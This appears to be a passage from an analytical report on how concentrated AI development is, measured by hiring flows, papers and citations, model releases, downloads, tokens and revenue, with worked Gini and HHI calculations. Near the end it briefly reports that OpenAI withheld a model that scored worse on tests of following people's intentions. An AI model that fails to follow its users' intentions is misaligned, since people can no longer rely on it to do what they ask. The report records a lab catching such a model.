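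The estimated exponent for American AI workers is 1.046, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.033 to 1.058. A company with ten times as many past hires is 10^1.046, or about 11.1, times as likely to make the next hire. If the smaller company's total grew by 20% in a year, the larger one's would grow by about 22%. This advantage is small, but it compounds. For non-AI workers, the exponent is below 1 in all three markets, so large recruiters tend to lose some of their relative lead.

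| | United States | Europe | Southeast Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent, AI | 1.046 | 1.035 | 1.239 |
| Exponent, non-AI | 0.965 | 0.960 | 0.972 |
| Core companies that stay in the core each year, AI | 72.6% | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| Core companies that stay in the core each year, non-AI | 90.5% | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Outsiders that enter the core each year, AI | 3.6% | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Outsiders that enter the core each year, non-AI | 1.1% | 1.2% | 2.8% |

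An exponent above 1 does not prove that hiring causes more hiring. A rich company with interesting work would attract many people every year even if nobody cared how many it had hired before. The model can include such lasting differences between companies, but Li and colleagues did not estimate them and acknowledge that these differences may explain part of the result.

### Growing inequality among changing leaders

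The lower rows of the table cover the core, which is the 10% of companies with the highest PageRank. A company's PageRank rises when it hires from central companies. Companies dropped out of the AI core far more often than out of the non-AI core. In the United States, 27.4% of companies in the AI core dropped out in an average year, compared with 9.5% in the non-AI core.

The company that hires the most AI workers can change even as hiring becomes more unequal, because the Gini coefficient ignores which company holds which share. For example, ten companies might together hire 100 AI workers a year. In the first year, company A hires 46 and the others hire 6 each. In the second year, company B hires 64 and the others hire 4 each. The leader changes from A to B, while the Gini coefficient rises from 0.36 to 0.54 and the HHI from 0.24 to 0.42.

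The example also shows why the stock can be less concentrated than the flow. Over the two years combined, A hired 50 workers, B hired 70 and the others hired 10 each, which gives an HHI of 0.21, lower than in either year. If the top hirer keeps changing, several companies can build large research staffs even though one company dominates each year's hiring.

Li and colleagues found high turnover alongside growing inequality, but they give only the average retention over twelve yearly changes, so their figures don't show whether turnover increased. The American AI network had 2,255 companies in 2022, so its core was about 225 companies. A company that falls from 220th place to 230th counts as turnover, and the same five companies could lead every year with little effect on the retention rate.

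Some of the turnover in the core is probably noise. Companies in the AI network gained only about five AI workers a year on average, so one or two people changing jobs could move a company into or out of the core. Non-AI flows are roughly a hundred times larger and should be steadier for that reason alone. A fairer comparison would calculate retention from a random sample of non-AI moves the same size as the AI network.

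A company's place in the network seems to help predict its value, even after accounting for headcount. When the logarithm of a company's PageRank rose by one standard deviation, its enterprise value was about 2.3% higher the following year, after allowing for assets and the number of AI and other employees. Li and colleagues also matched 139 companies that had jumped up the ranking with similar companies that had not. Enterprise value was about 10% higher on average after the jump, though the evidence on earnings was inconclusive. Good business prospects could attract both workers and investors, so neither result shows that hiring from central companies makes a company more valuable.

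### Which workers and companies are missing

The study does not cover most frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the period, so a researcher who left Google for either one does not appear in the network. Google DeepMind's hires count towards its parent, Alphabet, but only if they came from another listed American company. New graduates are missing because their last position was at a university. Software engineers who moved into their first AI job are in the non-AI network, because the classification depends on the job they left.

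The keywords also cover much more than frontier research. They include "logistic regression", "fraud detection", "virtual reality" and "semiconductor", so a bank's fraud analyst counts the same as someone who designs language models. This helps explain why JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors were among the ten most central American companies in 2022, behind Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. In Europe, the consulting firms Accenture and Capgemini ranked highest. These results are useful for studying how AI skills spread through the economy, but they are weak evidence of who can build a frontier model.

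Another limitation is that the study largely predates the race to build products like ChatGPT. Li and colleagues stopped at 2022 because the records capture fewer job changes after that.

### Whether the Gini coefficient would have risen anyway

The yearly coefficients include only companies that hired at least one AI worker that year. Adding the companies that hired none would put a flat stretch at the start of the Lorenz curve and squeeze the rest into a narrower space. If a fraction p of all companies hired someone, the area under the curve would shrink by the factor p, and the coefficient for all companies would be:

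G_all = 1 − p(1 − G)

On average, about 19% of the listed companies were in the AI network in a given year. If this share, p, had been 0.19 in both 2010 and 2022, G_all would have risen from 0.92 to 0.96. But p probably grew as AI jobs spread to more industries. Because 1 − G fell from 0.398 to 0.215, G_all fell if p grew by more than 85%. For example, if p went from 0.10 to 0.25, G_all would have fallen from 0.96 to 0.95. Inequality may therefore have increased among companies that hired AI workers while decreasing among listed companies as a whole.

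The number of recorded hires also affects the Gini coefficient. In Southeast Asia, only eight companies gained AI workers in 2010, and all eight gained the same number, so the coefficient was 0. With so few recorded moves, that result would be expected even if the companies were very different.

The same thing can happen in larger markets. Suppose ten companies hire 100, 10, 10, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 AI workers. Their Gini coefficient is 0.79. Records that capture a tenth of these hires might show only three companies, hiring 10, 1 and 1 workers, which gives a coefficient of 0.50. Better records or a general increase in hiring could then raise the coefficient even if the companies' relative sizes stayed the same. The steady coefficient for non-AI jobs doesn't rule this out, because those flows were large enough from the start for the effect to be small.

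The rise from 0.602 to 0.785 is still evidence that large recruiters pulled ahead of small ones, especially because the Lorenz curves for all three markets moved away from the line of equal shares. It is uncertain how much of the rise reflects a real change in companies' behaviour. The combined share of the ten largest recruiters each year would be more useful for judging concentration.

### Headcounts and pay at frontier developers

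Company filings give some idea of headcount since 2022. Anthropic's staff grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* reported that OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year.

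If OpenAI hired at a steady pace to meet that target, it had about 6,900 employees at the end of September, and Anthropic had 44% of the two companies' combined staff. If OpenAI did not grow, Anthropic's share was 54%. In both cases the split was nearly even, with an HHI between 0.50 and 0.51.

These totals include salespeople, lawyers and product managers as well as researchers, and much of OpenAI's planned hiring was for sales and product development. Even "researcher" is a loose category, since OpenAI uses the word for everyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or maintain infrastructure.

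An analyst could weight employees by pay, assuming that the most sought-after researchers are paid the most. Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $322,000 per employee for three months, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). About $1.1 billion of this was stock. The remainder, which includes benefits and payroll taxes, was about $115,000 per employee. Each developer's share of total pay would therefore depend heavily on how investors valued the company, and a rise in Anthropic's share price could be mistaken for an influx of talent.

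Filings don't show where new employees came from, so they can't be used to extend the study of flows beyond 2022. Individual cases suggest that counts of ordinary job changes would miss some important moves. In August 2025, Anthropic hired the three founders of the London start-up HumanLoop and most of its engineers and researchers without buying the company, according to City AM's *Anthropic*. A network would show this as a few separate moves, although it affected the start-up much like a takeover.

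### Research capacity when agents do the work

Headcount is a good measure of research capacity only if people do most of the research. Developers now give a growing share of it to AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on a computer. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). Before June, agents worked fewer total hours than people. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reported that by October each researcher was running 5.7 days of agent work per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May.

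The number of hours agents work is a poor guide to how much they achieve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25% of assignments to write code for running finished models. Part of the improvement may have come from researchers changing which tasks they delegated, a caveat that Infobae also reports.

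Anthropic's figures are more dramatic but harder to interpret. Mint reports that Claude wrote 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. More code does not necessarily mean more research, and OpenAI warns that it is uncertain how its own measurements of code relate to progress.

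In a survey at OpenAI, the median researcher said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is at least as productive as a full team without agents, the agents multiply each person's output by at least 1/0.6, or about 1.7. This rough estimate takes answers to a hypothetical question at face value and assumes that output is proportional to staff.

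Shares of headcount are misleading measures of research capacity when some developers have better agents or more compute to run them. They would still be accurate if agents multiplied output equally at every developer. But suppose two developers each have 1,000 researchers, and agents multiply output by 1.7 at the first and have no effect at the second. The first then has 63% of their combined capacity and the second has 37%.

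The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. At that rate, the median researcher would use $600,000 worth over 250 working days, more than Anthropic's yearly cost per employee excluding stock.

Research capacity depends increasingly on compute. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and its own use of Claude, while its entire staff cost about $3.1 billion over the same period, including stock. A developer with few employees and a lot of spare compute may be able to do more research than one would expect from its headcount.

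People still matter most for choosing what to work on. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. If so, the number of people who can do those tasks well may become a better measure of research talent than total headcount, though it is much harder to find in company filings.

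## Publications and citations

Analysts who wanted to compare AI companies started with research papers. Papers are public and dated, and they usually name each author's employer, so analysts can assign them to organisations. Free databases such as OpenAlex index them, and researchers post many AI papers on the preprint site arXiv before peer review.

Companies also had good reasons to publish. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) mentions that open research attracted talented staff and that the technology giants mostly worked in neighbouring markets, where they did not compete directly. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now sell rival versions of the same product, so they probably have more to lose by publishing.

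### The first comparisons

In 2023, Cottier and colleagues compared companies by papers, citations, largest training run and adopted innovations. They used 66,175 AI papers published between 2010 and mid-2023. Google and Microsoft had the most papers and citations, while OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind had the most citations per paper. Huawei and Tencent ranked fourth and sixth by number of papers but much lower by citations per author. OpenAI had the largest training run, for GPT-4.

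Cottier and colleagues measured adoption by tracing which published techniques were used in the ten largest publicly documented language models. Google's techniques were the most common, and OpenAI's appeared about a third as often. Either Google or OpenAI led in 2023, depending on the measure.

Companies as a group had also been gaining on universities. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Industry's share of the largest models rose much faster, from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Paper counts alone would have badly understated how far large-model development had shifted to companies.

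Stanford HAI finds that universities produced 68.1% of AI papers in 2024 and industry 11.5%. These shares cover all AI papers in computer science, so they are not comparable with the 38%, which covers only leading conferences. Industry had 6 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, down from 19 in 2022.

Google alone had seven papers among those 100, and Microsoft had five, so the figure of six apparently leaves out papers that company researchers wrote with academics, which are counted separately. Some of the decline could therefore be a move towards joint papers. The 2024 list may also change as citations accumulate.

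### Dividing the credit

When a paper has authors from several institutions, an analyst can give each institution full credit, divide one credit among them, or credit only the first author's institution.

| Paper | Month | First author | Second author | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March | University A | None | 3 |
| 2 | March | University B | Company | 50 |
| 3 | April | University A | None | 3 |
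| 4 | April | University B | Company | 16 |
| 5 | May | University A | Company | 8 |
| 6 | May | Company | University B | 20 |

The shares below come from the same six papers. The last row divides each paper's citations equally between its authors.

| Rule | Company | University A | University B | Gini | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| Fractional credit | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
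| First authors only | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Citations, fractional | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The company leads under full credit because it contributed to four papers. University A overtakes it under fractional credit because it wrote two papers alone. The company comes last when only first authors count. It ranks first again by citations, largely because of paper 2.

Giving every country full credit for a paper also makes percentages ambiguous. Stanford HAI counts this way, and the ten leading countries' credits for the 100 most-cited papers of 2024 add up to 155. American authors contributed to 46 of those papers, which is 46% of the papers but at most 30% of the credits. The shares in an HHI must add up to 1, so they have to be shares of the credits.

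Missing affiliations also make country shares uncertain. OpenAlex has no country for 39.3% of the AI papers from 2024, so China's share is 17.8% of all papers but 29% of those with a known country.

### First authors and missing institutions

*Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) studied who wrote 692 papers on bias in AI systems. It found a Gini coefficient of 0.5885 across 703 institutions when counting all authors, and 0.3867 across 369 institutions when counting only first authors. It concluded that leadership of this research was more broadly distributed than participation in it.

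The two coefficients cover different lists, however. The lower one leaves out 334 of the 703 institutions because they supplied authors but never a first author. The formula used earlier for companies that hired nobody, G_all = 1 − p(1 − G), includes them with a count of zero. Here p is 369/703, or 0.525, so the coefficient for first authors becomes 1 − 0.525 × 0.613 = 0.68. Across the same 703 institutions, first authorship was more unequal than authorship overall, which reverses the conclusion.

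In research on general fairness methods, Google ranked first among the leading institutions, with 18.6% of contributions by all authors. Its share of first authors was 9.6%, behind Carnegie Mellon with 15.8% and Cornell with 10.5%. The all-author measure counts an institution once for each author, so it favors companies that put large teams on their papers.

First authorship is informative in most AI research because the first author has usually done most of the work. Mathematicians normally list authors alphabetically, so a first-author count of their papers would favor people whose surnames come early in the alphabet.

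Citations are distributed much more unequally than papers. Among 692 papers on AI bias, the median paper had 9 citations and the mean was 93.5. The three most-cited papers had more than a fifth of all the citations, so an institution's share of citations could depend on whether it had an author on one of them.

### Short and long windows

The period covered can matter as much as the credit rule. For the period from 1 March to 20 August 2026, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, found 1,712 mathematics papers on arXiv whose authors disclosed a substantive contribution from AI, such as constructing a proof. Across 744 universities and similar institutions, the Gini coefficient was 0.606 for the whole period but between 0.291 and 0.471 in each month.

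Jin and colleagues explain that institutions that post papers regularly get further ahead of occasional ones as the months add up. The six-paper example shows that the Gini coefficient can also rise over a longer period because the monthly figure leaves out any institution with no first author that month. Each month, two institutions have one first-authored paper each, so the monthly coefficient for first authors is 0. Over three months the totals are 1, 3 and 2, and the coefficient is 0.22. If all three institutions are counted every month, the monthly coefficient is 0.33, and pooling the months lowers it to 0.22.

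If the list of institutions stays fixed, pooling the months cannot raise the Gini coefficient above the monthly average, weighted by the number of papers. The coefficient is the average gap between institutions' totals divided by twice the average total. The gap between two institutions' pooled totals is at most the sum of their monthly gaps, and it is smaller if each leads in some months. The jump to 0.606 must therefore come from institutions that drop off the list in months when they post nothing.

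The HHI avoids this problem because an institution with no papers adds nothing to it. In the example, the HHI is 0.50 in each month and 0.39 for the three months combined. Pooling the same papers therefore raises measured inequality but lowers measured concentration.

The direction of a trend can depend on whether the unit is the institution or the individual author. Between March and August, the monthly Gini coefficient rose from 0.381 to 0.471 for institutions but fell from 0.416 to 0.320 for individual authors. The number of papers grew from 73 to 632 over the same months, and larger counts alone can raise a Gini coefficient, as they can with hires.

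The main risk of counting over longer periods is that old research hides recent changes. Cottier and colleagues counted only the citations each paper received in its year of publication and the next three years, so that older papers would not have more time to collect them. This makes individual papers comparable, but a company that had published since 2010 still had many more papers than a newcomer such as Anthropic, which the publication rankings left out.

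### Developers that publish selectively

A developer that keeps its best methods secret can lead in capability but barely appear in publication data. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and two colleagues looked for papers led by 317 AI start-ups worth at least $1 billion, a group that excludes listed companies such as Google and Meta. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports that 52.4% of the start-ups had never led a paper. In 2025 the 317 companies together led 950 papers, about 0.1% of the world's AI papers.

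That percentage depends on a total of 919,486 papers, more than three times the 258,000 that Stanford HAI counted in computer science for 2024. Using the smaller total would raise the companies' share to only about 0.4%.

Among these start-ups, OpenAI had 39.4% of all citations since 1998. Megvii, a Chinese facial-recognition company, had 26.6%, and Hugging Face, which hosts open models, had 6.9%. The HHI for citations is therefore between 0.23 and 0.25, equivalent to about four equal companies. This would poorly describe frontier AI, because Megvii is not a frontier developer and the top three exclude Anthropic, which is.

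OpenAI publishes little for its size. The company has about 4,500 people, but only eight of its researchers had written five or more papers. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) analyses 180 OpenAI publications from 2015 to 2025, about 16 a year, and 424 articles from the company's website. Many of those articles are announcements, but OpenAI also publishes research on its website, including its 2026 estimates of how much work its agents do.

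Databases can miss even formal papers. Cottier and colleagues added 82 OpenAI works by hand because OpenAlex returned so few. 장 writes in *기업가치 10억달러 넘는 AI 기업 52.4%는 논문이 0편* that the start-up figures also omit research with no stated affiliation and documents circulated only within a company.

Developers keep some results secret for security reasons. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), they said they had restricted access to the findings. Paper counts leave out this work, though it may be some of the most consequential research the two companies did that year.

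Selective publication can bias a concentration figure in either direction. If the leading developer is the most secretive, its share of papers understates its share of development, and the field looks less concentrated than it is. If smaller rivals stop publishing first, the leader's share of papers overstates its lead. To correct for this, an analyst would need to know how much each developer withholds, and developers have little reason to disclose that.

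### When papers become cheap

AI has also made papers easier to produce, which makes paper counts a less reliable measure of how much research was done. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited authors to five submissions each for 2027. Its program committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Even with the limit, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, roughly twice the approximately 800 that earlier editions received.

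Submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, rose from roughly 7,000 in 2024 to 12,000 in 2025 and nearly 20,000 in 2026. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) links this growth to manuscripts becoming easier to write, although more people working on AI would also produce more submissions. On arXiv, submissions since late 2025 have risen most sharply in mathematics and statistics and have not accelerated in the same way in the AI categories. Counts of AI papers may therefore be less distorted so far than counts of mathematics papers.

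A developer with enough compute can now raise its share of publications almost at will by generating papers with AI. IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI released about 700 AI-generated mathematics papers in October 2026. That is nearly four times the 180 publications from OpenAI's first eleven years. If a database added them to the 950 papers that the 317 start-ups led in 2025, OpenAI would have at least 42% of the new total. Its share of the group's research effort would have changed much less.

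It is also becoming less clear who should get the credit. Jin and colleagues cite one paper by Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable 5, and another whose only listed author is Claude. Dividing credit equally among authors would give a model half the credit for the first paper and all of it for the second. More often, authors acknowledge the model as a tool. Jin and colleagues found 3,575 mathematics papers that disclosed some use of AI, including help with language or code. OpenAI's systems appeared in 60% of these and Anthropic's in 22%. The Gini coefficients for institutions cover only universities and similar institutions, so OpenAI gets no credit in them for any of this work.

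### Influence over open research

Publication shares are still good evidence for narrower claims about who shapes open research. A developer that publishes nothing gives outside researchers no methods to build on, so a share of zero accurately reflects its influence on open research, however capable its models are.

Klinger and colleagues found that AI research involving companies was more influential than academic research, but covered a narrower range of topics. Company researchers specialised in methods that need a lot of data and compute, and did less work on other methods, ethics and uses such as health. In research on AI bias, papers on general fairness methods supply definitions and tests that people in other areas use. Shrestha and colleagues found that 58.3% of these papers had first authors based in the United States.

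Citations are probably a better measure of a developer's influence than paper counts, because a developer can publish many papers that few people read. Adoption of its techniques is a better measure still, since researchers can cite a technique without using it. But adoption can be traced only when developers describe how they built their models, and Cottier and colleagues could include only models with public documentation.

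## Released models, downloads and revenue

Anthropic barely appears in rankings of research papers, yet it now reports more revenue than OpenAI. Analysts can avoid some of the problems with papers by instead measuring the models developers release, the downloads those models get, or the revenue they earn. Which developer leads, and by how much, depends on the measure.

### Counting models

*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) counted 418 AI models released between January 2018 and February 2025, using Stanford University's Ecosystem Graph, a public catalogue of general-purpose models. No more than two new organisations appeared in any year before 2021, but 95 appeared in 2023. By the end of 2024, more than 150 organisations had released at least one model.

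Eight makers released roughly 52% of the models, and more than a hundred others released the rest. The most prolific maker alone released about 17%. The paper describes the 52% as the combined share of "the next seven most prolific producers", but that figure must include the leader. Otherwise the top eight would have released 69%, leaving only about 130 models for smaller makers, and the paper's chart shows 203.

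These figures give an HHI of 0.05 to 0.08, equivalent to 12 to 21 makers with equal shares. By this measure, making models is less concentrated than owning compute, which had an HHI of 0.12 to 0.16 at the end of 2025. Cebrian and colleagues describe model-making as decentralising, and the number of makers has clearly grown. They estimate that concentration fell by about 28% a year, but the confidence interval includes no change.

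Counting released models gives a small university model the same weight as a frontier model. An alternative is to weight models by training compute. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations, 115 times that of DeepSeek-V3. Suppose developer A releases one model the size of GPT-4.5 and developer B releases 17 the size of DeepSeek-V3. B then has 94% of the models but 13% of the training compute.

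If the whole catalogue were weighted by training compute, the HHI would depend almost entirely on who made the models that used the most compute. Kumar and Manning found that each tenfold band of training compute contains about as many models as the band below it. Over four such bands, the top quarter of the models would account for 90% of the compute.

Weighting by compute also penalises efficient models. DeepSeek-V3 would count for less than 1% of GPT-4.5, even though Du attributes the gap to DeepSeek's more efficient design, which uses only a small part of the network for each token. The data are also poor, with about two-fifths of new models in the catalogue lacking even a parameter count (the number of weights), let alone a figure for training compute.

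### Influence over benchmarks

Cebrian and colleagues contrast how concentrated model-making is with how concentrated influence is over benchmarks, the tests that developers use to compare models. They took benchmarks from a public registry, scored each one by its citations and by how many software developers had bookmarked its code, and divided the score among its authors' institutions. They report that the scores of the 424 institutions have a Gini coefficient of 0.89 and that the leading institution has a 31% share, nearly twice the largest model maker's 17%.

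These numbers are inconsistent. A 31% share alone would contribute 0.096 to the HHI, but the paper reports an HHI of 0.042, which is impossible if any institution has more than about 20%. A separate table gives a Gini coefficient of 0.675 and an HHI of 0.020. The figure of 0.89 also appears on a chart of benchmarks by country, so it may not describe institutions.

Whether influence over benchmarks is more concentrated than model-making depends on which figures are right. If the top three institutions have 31%, 9% and 8% of the influence, the HHI is at least 0.11 and influence is more concentrated, as Cebrian and colleagues conclude, but if the HHI is 0.020 or 0.042, influence is less concentrated. A Gini coefficient of 0.89, even if correct, would not settle the question, because more than 300 of the 424 institutions have almost no influence, and including so many of them raises the coefficient.

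### Downloads

Some released models attract hardly any users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) takes Hugging Face downloads as a rough measure of use. It covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025, and tracks the HHI and the Gini coefficient by model, developer and country.

Raw download counts are misleading because software often fetches old models automatically. One popular program downloads a small, outdated model whenever its developers test a new version. The study therefore counts each user at most once per model per day, and its main analysis excludes downloads of models more than a year old.

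Concentration fell at all three levels, then began to rise again in 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI had between 40% and 60% of downloads. The image generator Stable Diffusion then attracted thousands of hobbyists, who published their own adaptations of it. The share of downloads held by developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than half. In 2025 DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team reversed part of this change, together taking 14% of downloads of models from the previous year. The trend looks much the same if the analysis includes only models less than six months old.

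*Economies of Open Intelligence* gives HHIs for 2021 of about 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers, but the two figures are probably swapped. An HHI cannot exceed the largest share, so 0.6 would require one developer to have at least 60% of downloads, and the top three together had no more than about 60%. American developers together had over 60%, which would put the HHI for countries above 0.36, higher than the reported 0.3.

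The study also lists the ten most downloaded developers of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, with shares from 16.4% down to 2.2%. The formula for incomplete lists gives an HHI between 0.046 and 0.057, or an effective number of 18 to 22 developers. This HHI is about as low as the HHI for model counts.

Part of the reason is that this list credits whoever uploaded the model. The account with 16.4%, lmstudio-community, specialises in converting other developers' models into versions that need less memory. DeepSeek is next with 9.6%. If everything lmstudio-community uploaded were a DeepSeek model, crediting DeepSeek instead would raise the HHI as a merger would, by 2 × 0.164 × 0.096, or about 0.03. Other charts in the study do credit the original developer.

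Downloads are a poor measure of frontier development. They leave out Anthropic's best models, because Claude cannot be downloaded. OpenAI's share comes largely from older models that analyse images or transcribe speech. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. A company may also download a model once and serve a million customers with it. The study cites an estimate by Nagle and Yue that closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, which would leave even a developer with every download only a fifth of usage.

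### Tokens and spending

Most use of frontier models goes through apps and paid services, where data on market shares are hard to obtain, as OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) points out. One of the few published figures comes from *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), which reports an HHI of 0.202 for requests to open-weight models through a hosting service, about four times the figure for downloads. This HHI includes only frequently used model families. If those families received 70% of all requests, they would contribute 0.7² × 0.202, or about 0.10, to an HHI for the whole market.

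Several academic studies use data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models from competing developers. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) analyses 380 trillion tokens that OpenRouter handled between January 2024 and April 2026. By April 2026, requests in which a model used an outside tool made up about half of all tokens. Their share of spending had risen more slowly than their share of tokens because their price per token fell.

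Price differences can also make a developer's share of tokens very different from its share of spending. In March 2026, according to Du, models on OpenRouter cost from 1 cent to $150 per million input tokens. Suppose two developers each sell a trillion tokens, one at $5 per million and the other at 50 cents. The HHI would be 0.50 by tokens and 0.83 by spending.

OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's tokens, and its customers are unusual in that seven in ten use models from at least two providers. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which also used data from Microsoft's cloud, found that most firms concentrate their use on one model.

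Google says it processes 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, and Borri and colleagues estimate that all providers worldwide process between 5 and 7 quadrillion. That would give Google between 46% and 64% of the total, enough on its own to put the HHI above 0.2. Much of Google's volume presumably comes from free features in its own products, so its share is weak evidence of what customers choose to pay for.

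Du provides a rare series of HHIs for access to models. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, while the top four developers' combined share fell from about 95% to 81%. OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%, and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13%. Du calls the latest figure "moderately concentrated", using thresholds that American authorities abandoned in 2023, but it counts as highly concentrated under the current ones.

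More seriously, it is unclear what these are shares of. The data sources Du describes cover prices and model characteristics, not sales. DeepSeek's 13% is unlikely to be a share of revenue, since the six leading Chinese firms together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The fall in concentration may well be real, but relying on the exact figures would be risky.

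### Revenue and how companies book it

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, with $11.6 billion (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*, 2026) to OpenAI's $6.7 billion (Reuters, *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate*, 2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, and OpenAI's was about $10 billion (Expansión, *OpenAI no logra generar los ingresos que esperaba y enciende las alarmas*, 2026). Anthropic had 63% of the two companies' combined revenue in both quarters.

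Anthropic and OpenAI account for sales through cloud partners differently. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude to their cloud customers, keep a fee and pass on the rest. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the fee as an expense. OpenAI does not include revenue from sales through cloud partners, according to Reuters.

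OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue for September (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was approaching $70 billion, then gave a figure of almost $50 billion for the same month. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the figures differed mainly because OpenAI had tried to produce one comparable with Anthropic's.

An analyst could instead adjust Anthropic's revenue to match OpenAI's method, but the fees Anthropic pays cloud providers are uncertain. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) calculates that they averaged about 16 cents per dollar of cloud sales in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's fees to all its sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. That increase alone equals 35% of its cloud sales for the period, though some of the money may have gone to partners other than cloud providers.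 The table applies the proportions from that half-year to the third quarter.

| Treatment of Anthropic's cloud sales | Anthropic ($bn) | OpenAI ($bn) | Anthropic's share of the two | HHI of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted in full | 16.8 | 10 | 63% | 0.53 |
| Counted after fees | 14.0 | 10 | 58% | 0.51 |
| Left out | 8.7 | 10 | 47% | 0.50 |

The middle row seems the fairer comparison because a company would normally record at least its own share of such sales, although Reuters' description of OpenAI's method fits the bottom row best. The choice of row can change which company ranks first, but it barely changes the HHI.

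Anthropic's lead probably grew in the autumn. Its annualised revenue reached $81 billion in October, according to Understanding AI (2026). OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026). OpenAI calculates this figure by adding a yearly projection of recent usage to revenue from active subscriptions, rather than by multiplying one month's sales by 12.

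The two companies' share of the whole market depends on what the market includes. In August, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) compared their combined $105 billion with a generative AI total approaching $200 billion, which gave them just over half. Understanding AI puts annualised revenue for all of AI at $345 billion in October, of which the two had about $131 billion, or 38%.

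Both totals come from the research firm Exponential View. The two companies' revenue grew by about a quarter between these dates, so the fall in their share probably reflects a broader definition of the market. The larger total covers the entire AI "ecosystem" and may count some money twice, for example when a start-up charges customers for a product and pays Anthropic for the model behind it. The two companies contribute 0.15 to the HHI with the smaller total and 0.08 with the larger one. If no other seller is bigger than Anthropic, the HHI with the larger total is at most 0.22.

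Developers can also be ranked by number of users. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, Google's Gemini and Meta AI have about a billion each, and Claude probably has far fewer. About 8.5% of ChatGPT's users pay for a subscription. User counts can't be converted into market shares, because someone who uses three chatbots is counted three times.

### Models that developers keep to themselves

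Counts of releases, downloads and sales miss a model until its developer releases it. Axios reported in November 2026 that leading developers have internal models much stronger than their public ones. Some models may never be released. In September, OpenAI halted the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on tests of how well it follows people's intentions, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026). OpenAI had already trained the model and presumably learned from it, but a count of releases would leave it out.

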